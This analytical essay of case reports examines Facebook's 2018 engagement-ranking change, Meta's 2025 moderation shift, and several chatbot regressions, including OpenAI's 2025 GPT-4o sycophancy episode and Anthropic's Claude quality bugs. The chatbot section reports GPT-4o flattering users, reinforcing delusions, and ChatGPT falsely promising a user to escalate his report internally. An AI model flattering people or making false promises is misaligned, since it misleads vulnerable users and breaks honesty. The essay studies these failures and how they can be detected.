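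## Case reports: a recommendation feed and a moderation policy that changed course

In 2018 Facebook chose a new proxy for its News Feed, the ranked list of posts people see when they open the app. Over the next two years, user surveys, publishers, political parties and the company's own researchers gave it reasons to think that the proxy rewarded anger. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

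### A formula for meaningful interaction

Facebook announced on 11 January 2018 that it would favour posts from friends and family, and posts likely to start a conversation. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) presented the change as part of the company's purpose of building relationships, and Mosseri promised to keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook, and by the end of the month Fortune (2018) reported a fall of roughly 5%.

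The company also had a commercial motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe memos showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that employees feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. More conversation between friends would serve both the mission and the business, but Facebook needed a number to optimise, which it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

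A team put together the first version in just over a month, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and studied how extra likes or comments affected how much people posted. These were some of the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
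| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying them by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The formula did not distinguish hostile exchanges from friendly ones. Even with the reduction for strangers, angry comments from 30 strangers on a news story generate 270 points (30 comments × 30 points × 0.3), while likes from 200 friends on a wedding photo generate 200, if friends' likes count in full.

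The surveys could have prompted more caution. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned 30 points. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the research seemed limited because the document mentioned no questions about the content of posts or comments.

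### The first warnings

The earliest warning came in April 2018, when Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who opened the app on Android phones each day. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and more video. The company could change course within about five months when the warning was a loss of users.

That summer, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. This finding could be consistent with the experiment in which the new objective slightly increased the number of highly satisfied users. The experiment compared two ways of ranking much the same supply of posts, so it could have missed what happens when publishers start writing for the new formula. The surveys could reflect that change, but they could also reflect unrelated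 ones. For example, the March 2018 scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica may have made people more critical of everything Facebook did.

Complaints from publishers were even harder to interpret, because Facebook had told them to expect fewer readers. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 and Breitbart's by 46%. Republican leaders also complained to Facebook executives at a meeting in June. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, believed the company was trying to limit the spread of conservative posts. A manager could reasonably have concluded that people were objecting to their own loss of reach.

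In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, sent Facebook a more useful complaint. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the company could check his claim that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and made his staff feel pressure to produce them. He cited a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care, meanwhile, reached few people.

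In November 2018, a Facebook researcher checking Peretti's complaint found that links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and then found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher concluded that the financial incentives created by the algorithms did not appear to match the company's mission. The analysis gave Facebook independent support for part of the complaint ten months after the January launch, but it couldn't prove that the change was responsible, since people may always have clicked on controversial links.

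The next warning came from political parties. In April 2019, after a research trip to Europe, Facebook employees reported that parties in several countries blamed the 2018 change for rewarding attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties described feeling trapped in negative campaigning, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These complaints are somewhat credible because the parties were admitting to unflattering behaviour, although blaming an algorithm also gave them an excuse.

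A Washington Post investigation, republished in Stars and Stripes (2021), compared the Polish complaints with outside data. Sotrender, a social media analytics firm, found that negative posts from Polish parties were more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But one of the two largest parties, Civic Platform, had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. The data covered only official pages, and Facebook's report didn't name the party whose posts had become 80% negative. The figures therefore support the claim that Facebook rewarded negative posts more strongly than the claim that parties became more negative in response. Complaints also come mostly from those who are losing out, and the far-right Confederation party, whose emotional posts did well, had none about the algorithm.

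A study of local party pages in the United States had a better comparison, between Facebook and Twitter. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with Republican pages rose significantly on Facebook by the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter. That makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, cautioned that nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

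### When an objection counts as approval

From 2017, Facebook gave each of the five reaction emojis beside its like button five times the weight of a like, because it thought that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that one employee soon suspected this might favour spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg publicly encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show that they disliked something, but the ranking system counted each of these small complaints as five likes.

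In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, low-quality news and toxic political posts. That April, the company introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate number of them, though the documents don't show how it used this or with what effect. Demotion could also fail on the highest-scoring posts, because Facebook had set no upper limit on scores. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as much as a billion and would still appear at the top of the feed if the company halved their scores.

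In July 2019, employees proposed the simpler remedy of counting some reactions as no more than a like, or not at all. At the last minute, Facebook dropped a plan to do this worldwide. One employee later explained that colleagues had been wary of treating some emotions as better than others, and another had argued that angry posts might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. This was a serious objection, but giving every emotion the same high weight wasn't neutral either.

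The company had already reduced the weight of each reaction to four likes in 2018. In 2020 it cut that to one and a half, after further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before.

The lack of any downside is less surprising given how rare the reaction was. In one week, people clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would supply less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. They strongly affected a small number of posts but barely changed the total, so a team watching the total had little reason to look at them.

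### Fixes that had to protect the metric

Reshares were a larger part of the problem. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of reshared posts when they reached people who neither knew nor followed the original author. Colleagues later focused on one part of the formula, which promoted a post if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In tests, reducing this effect for political and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

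Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore using the proxy to judge a correction to that same proxy. A fix that eliminated 5% of comments, all of them insults, would serve the mission but still look like a loss. In August 2021, more than a year later, the company announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, as part of a response to user surveys.

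Facebook also had a measure closer to its mission, a survey that asked people whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes results that employees shared internally in November 2020. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". These ratings are ambiguous, because a respondent may simply be rejecting the other side's politics, but the pattern alarmed some staff.

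The team trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, then demoted those posts. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable content in the feed than the first, but it didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook adopted it. A fall in visits doesn't show that users were worse off, since they might have been glad to lose a reason for checking the app. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

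Employees had a similar argument after the US election that month. Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers, and some staff asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said the company had always meant the measure to be temporary. Sources told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had blocked or restricted two other tools because they would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this. He said one tool had worked less well than hoped and the other could punish publishers for comments they hadn't written.

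Facebook therefore responded slowly for several reasons. The complaints came from people with something to gain, and some conflicted with each other. The main dashboards also looked good. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that found MSI had been good for most metrics throughout 2018, including daily users and revenue. And any fix that treated some emotions or publishers differently exposed Facebook to charges of political bias. Broad trust surveys couldn't have resolved these problems either. In a Gallup-Knight poll from March 2020, cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), 60% of Americans thought the biggest technology companies were helping to divide the country further. That result came two years too late and didn't identify any feature Facebook could change.

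Facebook rejected much of this account. A spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook caused polarisation in general, but its internal researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded hostile posts. Facebook had better support for another defence, reported in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that engaging with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. According to one of its memos, people did consider posts from close connections more meaningful. The damage came from the weight on comments and reshares, so the company could have corrected that weight and still favoured posts from friends and family.

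### Fewer mistakes, or a different mission

By 2025 the company, now called Meta, was responding to the opposite complaint, that its moderation removed too much. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, a video from 7 January, Zuckerberg (2025) argued that if Meta wrongly removed even 1% of posts, it would affect millions of people. The 1% was an illustration, and was far above the share of wrongly removed posts that Meta measured later that year, after its moderation changes had taken effect.

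Meta would now use its automated filters only for illegal content and severe violations, and would act on less severe ones only after someone reported a post. It would also set a higher confidence threshold for removing content. Zuckerberg acknowledged that this was a trade-off and that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". In the same announcement, he ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and dropped some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. He also promised to recommend political posts again, saying users had begun asking for them, but gave no figures. In 2021 the company had cited user surveys as a reason to show people less politics.

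Some civil liberties groups saw Meta's changes as a correction. EFF was encouraged that Meta had recognised how many mistakes its automated systems made, and pointed to reports that these systems had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped the lighter restrictions would apply to everyone and not only to contested subjects in US politics. FIRE, an American free-speech group, found that the changes closely followed its 2024 recommendations.

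Other critics saw a change of mission. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg’s “updated” recipe for Meta* calls the decision a retreat from the company's earlier progress towards United Nations principles on business and human rights. It also disputes Zuckerberg's claim that Meta was returning to its roots, arguing that Facebook had never been a free-speech platform. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* interprets the decision as political. Meta said that moving moderation teams from California to Texas would reduce concern about bias, but Platformer points out that some teams had always worked there and that Zuckerberg had set the policies himself.

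Each reading fits a different part of the announcement. Requiring more confidence before removing a post under an existing rule can be a correction if the system had been removing too many innocent posts, whereas deleting a rule changes the target. In 2018 the company described its purpose as bringing people closer together, and in 2025 Zuckerberg described it as giving people a voice. Hostile comments might therefore count as drift if the baseline is the 2018 purpose but be acceptable if it is the 2025 one.

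Meta could test the view that its policy change was a correction by having reviewers judge a random sample of 2024 removals under that year's rules. If many were wrong, the old system had a real fault, whatever one thinks of the new rules. The company's published figures can't show this, because its worldwide precision figures begin only after the change.

### What Meta left up

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while the prevalence of most kinds of rule-breaking content was largely unchanged. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception, rising from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.09%, according to Engadget. Bullying and harassment also increased. Meta attributed the rise in violent content partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its efforts to avoid mistakes. When violent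 content became more prevalent again in the second quarter, Meta attributed the rise to the same efforts and took further steps to limit such content. Zuckerberg's trade-off therefore appeared in the official figures within months. Changes in how Meta labelled its samples make the later figures harder to compare with these.

Critics found much larger increases when they looked at abusive comments aimed at US politicians. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a count of these comments before and after the change.

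| Type of comment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted hate against lawmakers | 6,900 | More than 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment of lawmakers | 15,700 | 39,900 |
| Direct threats against President Trump | 800 | 1,900 |

These are raw counts, so they would also rise if politicians received more comments of every kind, as they might at the start of a new administration. The share of comments that were abusive would be better evidence. The counts are also consistent with Meta's claim that prevalence hardly changed. If hateful comments to lawmakers account for one in every 1,000 views of hateful content, quadrupling them raises total prevalence by only 0.3% of its previous level, too little to notice in a worldwide average.

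Relying on user reports for less severe violations also makes drift harder to detect. Reports used to be one check on what the filters had missed, but Meta now examines these violations only after someone reports them. A hateful post in a group whose members all agree with it may never be reported, in which case it won't lead to a removal, an appeal or a precision error. Only a random sample of what people view would include such posts.

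### Complaints about banned accounts

During 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had banned their accounts by mistake. A mistaken ban can be worse for the user than losing a post, because it can also cut them off from their messages, photos and customers. Outside checks are also weakest for account bans.

The number of accounts that Facebook restored in the EU after appeals shows that wrongful closures were common, but a half-yearly total doesn't show when a wave began or whether a single fault caused it. The scale and cause of the bans will remain open to dispute unless Meta publishes counts of successful appeals, broken down by the week it closed each account and the rule it applied. A sharp jump under one rule would suggest a fault in a particular classifier, while a gradual rise across many rules would look more like drift.

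Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* announced that the Board would, for the first time, examine the company's approach to disabling accounts. In December 2025, Meta also committed to continue reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure that it wasn't enforcing policies that no longer existed. An ordinary accuracy check could miss a wrongful ban under an abandoned rule, because the decision may have been correct when Meta made it.

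### Judging a warning after the event

The right warning is easy to find once everyone knows what went wrong. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to how Merrill and Oremus told the story of the angry reaction. Facebook's engineers had to give the new buttons some weight, and it was plausible to give stronger reactions more. When an employee raised the possibility of abuse, a colleague replied only that it was possible. At the time, they were guessing about what might happen and had no evidence from users.

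Disclosure adds another bias. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, describes a Harvard archive of more than 800 documents from Haugen's leak, but Haugen wanted to expose harm and so probably gathered more warnings than reassurances. Suppose employees raise 200 concerns about ranking in a year and ten prove serious. If a leak includes those ten and only ten of the others, the employees will seem to have been right half the time, when the true figure is 5%. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of choosing quotations selectively and argued that a company can't act on every idea its researchers have. Meta also chooses which of its own figures to publish. The released files have gaps too. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list a series of internal notes explaining MSI, but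 Gizmodo had withheld two parts as sensitive.

The documents are therefore much better evidence that Facebook had a particular warning by a particular date than that such warnings are usually right. They can't provide the false alarm rate that anyone designing an alarm would need, or show what would have happened to political debate if Facebook had never changed its formula.

It is fairer to judge Facebook by what it knew at the end of November 2018. By then, users had repeatedly reported a worse feed, a publisher had made a specific complaint, and a researcher had found the same pattern at 13 other publishers and domains. Facebook didn't yet have the parties' accounts or the research on angry reactions, so it had weak grounds for changing the formula worldwide. It had enough evidence, though, to give a random group of users a feed with less weight on angry reactions and distant reshares,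 and compare what they saw with what other users saw. Facebook routinely ran experiments like this, and when it finally removed the angry reaction from the formula almost two years later, user activity did not fall.

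## Case reports: chatbot users who noticed a change before the company's tests did

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's warnings comes from a leak, but some chatbot makers have published postmortems, their own accounts of a failure, including who noticed it and when. OpenAI and Anthropic have written unusually detailed ones. In each of the main cases below, users complained about a change that the company's tests had missed. Complaints about chatbots can be easier to check than complaints about feeds, because engineers can often put the same question to the old and new versions and compare the replies.

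Nobody writes a postmortem about a fault that nobody noticed, so these cases can show how complaints expose a change but not how often they do.

### An update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models to favor replies that score well on several reward signals, which measure such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

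The update did well in testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers made many versions and chose the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

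Before a release, experienced staff also talk to the model to check that it behaves as it should, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If the employees are right, managers had a more specific warning than the company admitted. By both accounts, managers launched the update because users had liked it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

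OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

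User feedback had therefore helped to cause the problem and get it approved, and then exposed it. The A/B test was a poor check on the training, as Goodhart's law would predict, because both favoured replies that pleased people. The open complaints described a pattern of behaviour and gave examples. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one reply, but people who had not received the compliment could read the reply about the cereal cafe and judge it for themselves.

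The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Many others may have kept enjoying the update, as participants in the sycophancy experiments enjoyed flattering replies. OpenAI's account includes no ratings from after the launch, so it is unclear whether average approval ever fell.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only where users eventually discover that a reply misled them. A few days later, it made the more useful promise to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

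### What the rollback left in place

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, also had problems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the restored one. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor.

Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 10% of its replies in January, 20% after an update in March, and 40% after another in April. Users complain about the April jump, and the company restores the March version. The complaints die down, but the chatbot still flatters users twice as often as it did in January. Comparing a chatbot only with its previous version can therefore reveal a sudden change but miss a gradual one.

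An earlier sign came in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. An alarm based on complaints would have missed these emails because the senders were delighted. Altman asked staff to look into the messages, but the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't establish how much the chatbot contributed to each crisis, but they do show that serious harm can occur while the people affected are still pleased with the product.

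Even a user who recognised the harm could have trouble reporting it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When he realised what had happened and said that OpenAI needed to know, ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally", which Adler describes as a false promise. A user who believed it would have had no reason to look for the real reporting form. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so automatic checks might have detected the problem without his report.

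In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which agreed with people less readily and challenged delusions. Its safety team then examined a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition, but a similar sample at the start of the year would have given OpenAI a baseline for judging the spring updates.

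### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude, which lowered the quality of its replies in the summer of 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began to send about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer conversations, where the replies were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

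The other two bugs arrived on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes kept Claude from considering the most likely next word. A workaround had hidden that bug since December 2024, until engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to tell from normal variation. Suppose users dislike 5% of ordinary replies and 50% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the share of disliked replies rises from 5% to about 5.4%. That rise is less than one standard deviation if the share normally varies by a tenth of its value from week to week. If 16% are misrouted, the share rises to 12.2%, which would be easy to notice.

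The harm was also uneven. A user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up questions, while other users noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the incident. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic. Users who reported a serious decline and users who said Claude was fine could therefore both be right about their own experience.

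Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If it writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, it may still pass a test that checks only the final program, even though the user had to wait for the correction. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback, so staff often couldn't read the replies people were complaining about. User reports were therefore useful for the examples they could give engineers to study, as well as for showing how many people were complaining.

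Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's seemingly routine server change. Anthropic removed the bug that produced stray characters on 2 September. On 4 September it deployed a fix for the routing error and reversed the faulty word-selection change for one model, Haiku 3.5. Users then reported problems with another model, Opus 3, that matched the same bug, which showed that the repair was incomplete. Anthropic reversed the change there on 12 September and closed the case on 17 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

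### Three changes to Claude Code

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, careless and less intelligent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms varied widely with when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the symptoms to three separate changes.

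| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons before answering | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic had lowered the default in response to complaints from some users that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, the lower setting was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change inside the product, but users soon complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find, but most people left it alone. A manager looking only at usage might have concluded that they were content with it. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the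 higher default.

The change of 26 March was meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every later step too, so Claude continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug probably also caused separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly. It got through human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of the sessions where engineers tried to reproduce it. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

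Anthropic tested the instruction to write shorter messages for several weeks before introducing it and saw no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers investigated by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One of these tests, which the company had not run before the complaints, showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

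A daily test with few tasks can easily miss a small drop in performance. A bug affected Claude Code from 26 to 28 January, as Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed in an online discussion of a website that tests the tool every day. A SWE-bench co-author observed there that the site seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, and suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times. SWE-bench is a set of programming problems. With 50 tasks, chance alone can give the daily score a standard deviation of up to seven percentage points. With 300 tasks run five times, it would be at most about 1.3 points. A three-point drop would be lost in the smaller test's daily variation but would probably show up within a few days in the larger one.

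One of the best-known complaints came from a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. A member of the Claude Code team, replying as bcherny, praised the depth of the analysis but disputed part of the diagnosis, saying that one of the changes had only hidden Claude's reasoning on screen. Users can be right that a system has become worse but wrong about the reason, so a company that rejects a complaint after disproving the user's explanation may miss a valid warning.

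*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame for the decline, and that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic denied that it had been less than open and said its postmortem fully documented the causes.

Outside measurements were little help. Nolan reports that the head of a security firm said his team had recorded a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that the newest Claude model introduced a security weakness in 52% of coding tasks, about the same as the 51% and 50% for two older models. The two firms measured different things. All three changes also affected Anthropic's products, not the underlying models, so testing a model directly would have missed them.

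### How long detection took

| | GPT-4o | Claude | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training that included users' ratings, combined with other changes | Three infrastructure bugs | Two deliberate changes and one bug |
| First complaints | Right after the launch of 24–25 April 2025 | Early August 2025 | Soon after 4 March 2026 |
| Investigation | Monitoring over the weekend of 26–27 April | Began in late August | Began in early March |
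| Fix | Rollback on 28–29 April | 2 to 16 September | 7 to 20 April |
| What the tests showed | Good results, though some staff were uneasy | No sign of the decline that users reported | No problem at first, then a 3% drop from one change |
| Longest time from change to fix | 5 days | 42 days on Anthropic's own platforms | 34 days |

In the Claude case, about three weeks passed between the first complaints and the investigation. A more sensitive alarm might have shortened that delay. It would have helped less in the Claude Code case, because Anthropic began to investigate almost immediately but couldn't reproduce what users described. Engineers needed better examples from users and needed to run the same version of the program as their customers.

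OpenAI reacted fastest because its update reached everyone within two days and produced replies that were easy to recognise as absurd. Technical failures can be fixed even faster. On 27 November 2026, when some requests to Anthropic's newest model were failing, the company deployed a fix six minutes after its first public notice, according to the log in its *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Software can count failed requests without waiting for complaints, but counting bad answers automatically is much harder. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes an August 2026 glitch in xAI's chatbot. xAI said that its services were operational. A monitor that checks only whether the servers respond counts a prompt but meaningless answer as a success.

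Of the three cases in the table, only the GPT-4o case was clearly value drift. The model's replies moved from helping people towards pleasing them, which OpenAI's published guidelines discourage. Anthropic's bugs made Claude perform worse but did not change its purpose. The lower reasoning default is a partial exception because Anthropic deliberately gave up some quality for speed, but it told users and later reversed the decision.

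This difference affects how quickly complaints would reveal other kinds of drift. A programmer whose code doesn't run knows that something is wrong and has every reason to report it, while someone whose mistaken belief a chatbot has confirmed does not. Anthropic took five or six weeks to deal with its longest-lasting quality faults, and a value drift that affects a similar share of replies may take longer. OpenAI's five days is a useful estimate only for a value drift that is unusually sudden and ridiculous.

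### A habit that spread slowly

OpenAI's later problem with goblins is a better guide to gradual change. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked whether it was overusing particular expressions. The check included goblins only because a safety researcher had come across a few mentions and asked to add them; nobody had complained about goblins specifically.

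Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, which is understandable because a word can rise by 175% and still be rare, for example by going from four replies in every 100,000 to 11.

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures. This time OpenAI broke the figures down by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which made the word about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful style had scored replies higher when they mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy setting, perhaps because OpenAI had reused some of the model's own writing as training data.

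OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the new model had the same habit. The company had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the habit there.

This was a harmless quirk with a distinctive word that anyone could search for, and it still took about four months to explain. A health chatbot could gradually become less likely to suggest that older patients see a specialist, with each reply looking reasonable and no single word revealing the change. Patients rarely know what the chatbot would have told them a year earlier or what it tells younger people, so few would complain. The company would probably have to test for the change by giving the chatbot the same set of cases every month, altering only the patient's age.

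### When nobody can find the fault

Companies also receive complaints about declines that never happened. In August 2025, a faulty upgrade made two of Anthropic's models worse for about two and a half days. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought Anthropic's admission notable because complaints that a model has deteriorated often turn out to be unfounded. People may think a model has declined because they remember their early successes with it and then give it harder tasks. People can also wrongly dismiss accurate complaints. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the many complaints about Claude Code were based on real problems.

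In the autumn of 2025, more and more users said that OpenAI's Codex had become worse. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), neither the main product figures nor the team's own use of Codex showed a decline, but the company still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. The engineers moved all of OpenAI's staff to the version customers used and improved the feedback tool so that they could trace a report to the exact hardware that had produced the reply. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

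They found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also connecting Codex to more outside software, and more of their sessions grew so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, which makes it less accurate when it happens repeatedly. Users also complained that tasks took longer, although the measured response delay had fallen. In a few of those sessions, Codex was retrying tasks after longer and longer waits. Both the complaints and the dashboard could be right, because users were describing the time to finish a task and the dashboard showed the delay in responses.

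OpenAI's investigation still missed a fault that the company had released on 1 October 2025, a month before it published its findings. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, a Codex user, explains that the fault changed the settings available to the programs that Codex starts on a user's computer. On certain computers, those programs then fell back on slower methods without showing an error, so, as Fitch points out, users could say little more than that Codex felt slow. OpenAI had compared releases from before and after the change and found that they performed equally well, presumably because its test machines didn't have the affected settings. On 8 January 2026 Fitch posted the cause, measurements and a way to reproduce the fault, and a fix followed the next day, 100 days after the fault was released. When an investigation finds nothing, the complaints may still be valid, because the engineers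 may not have tested the conditions in which the problem occurs.

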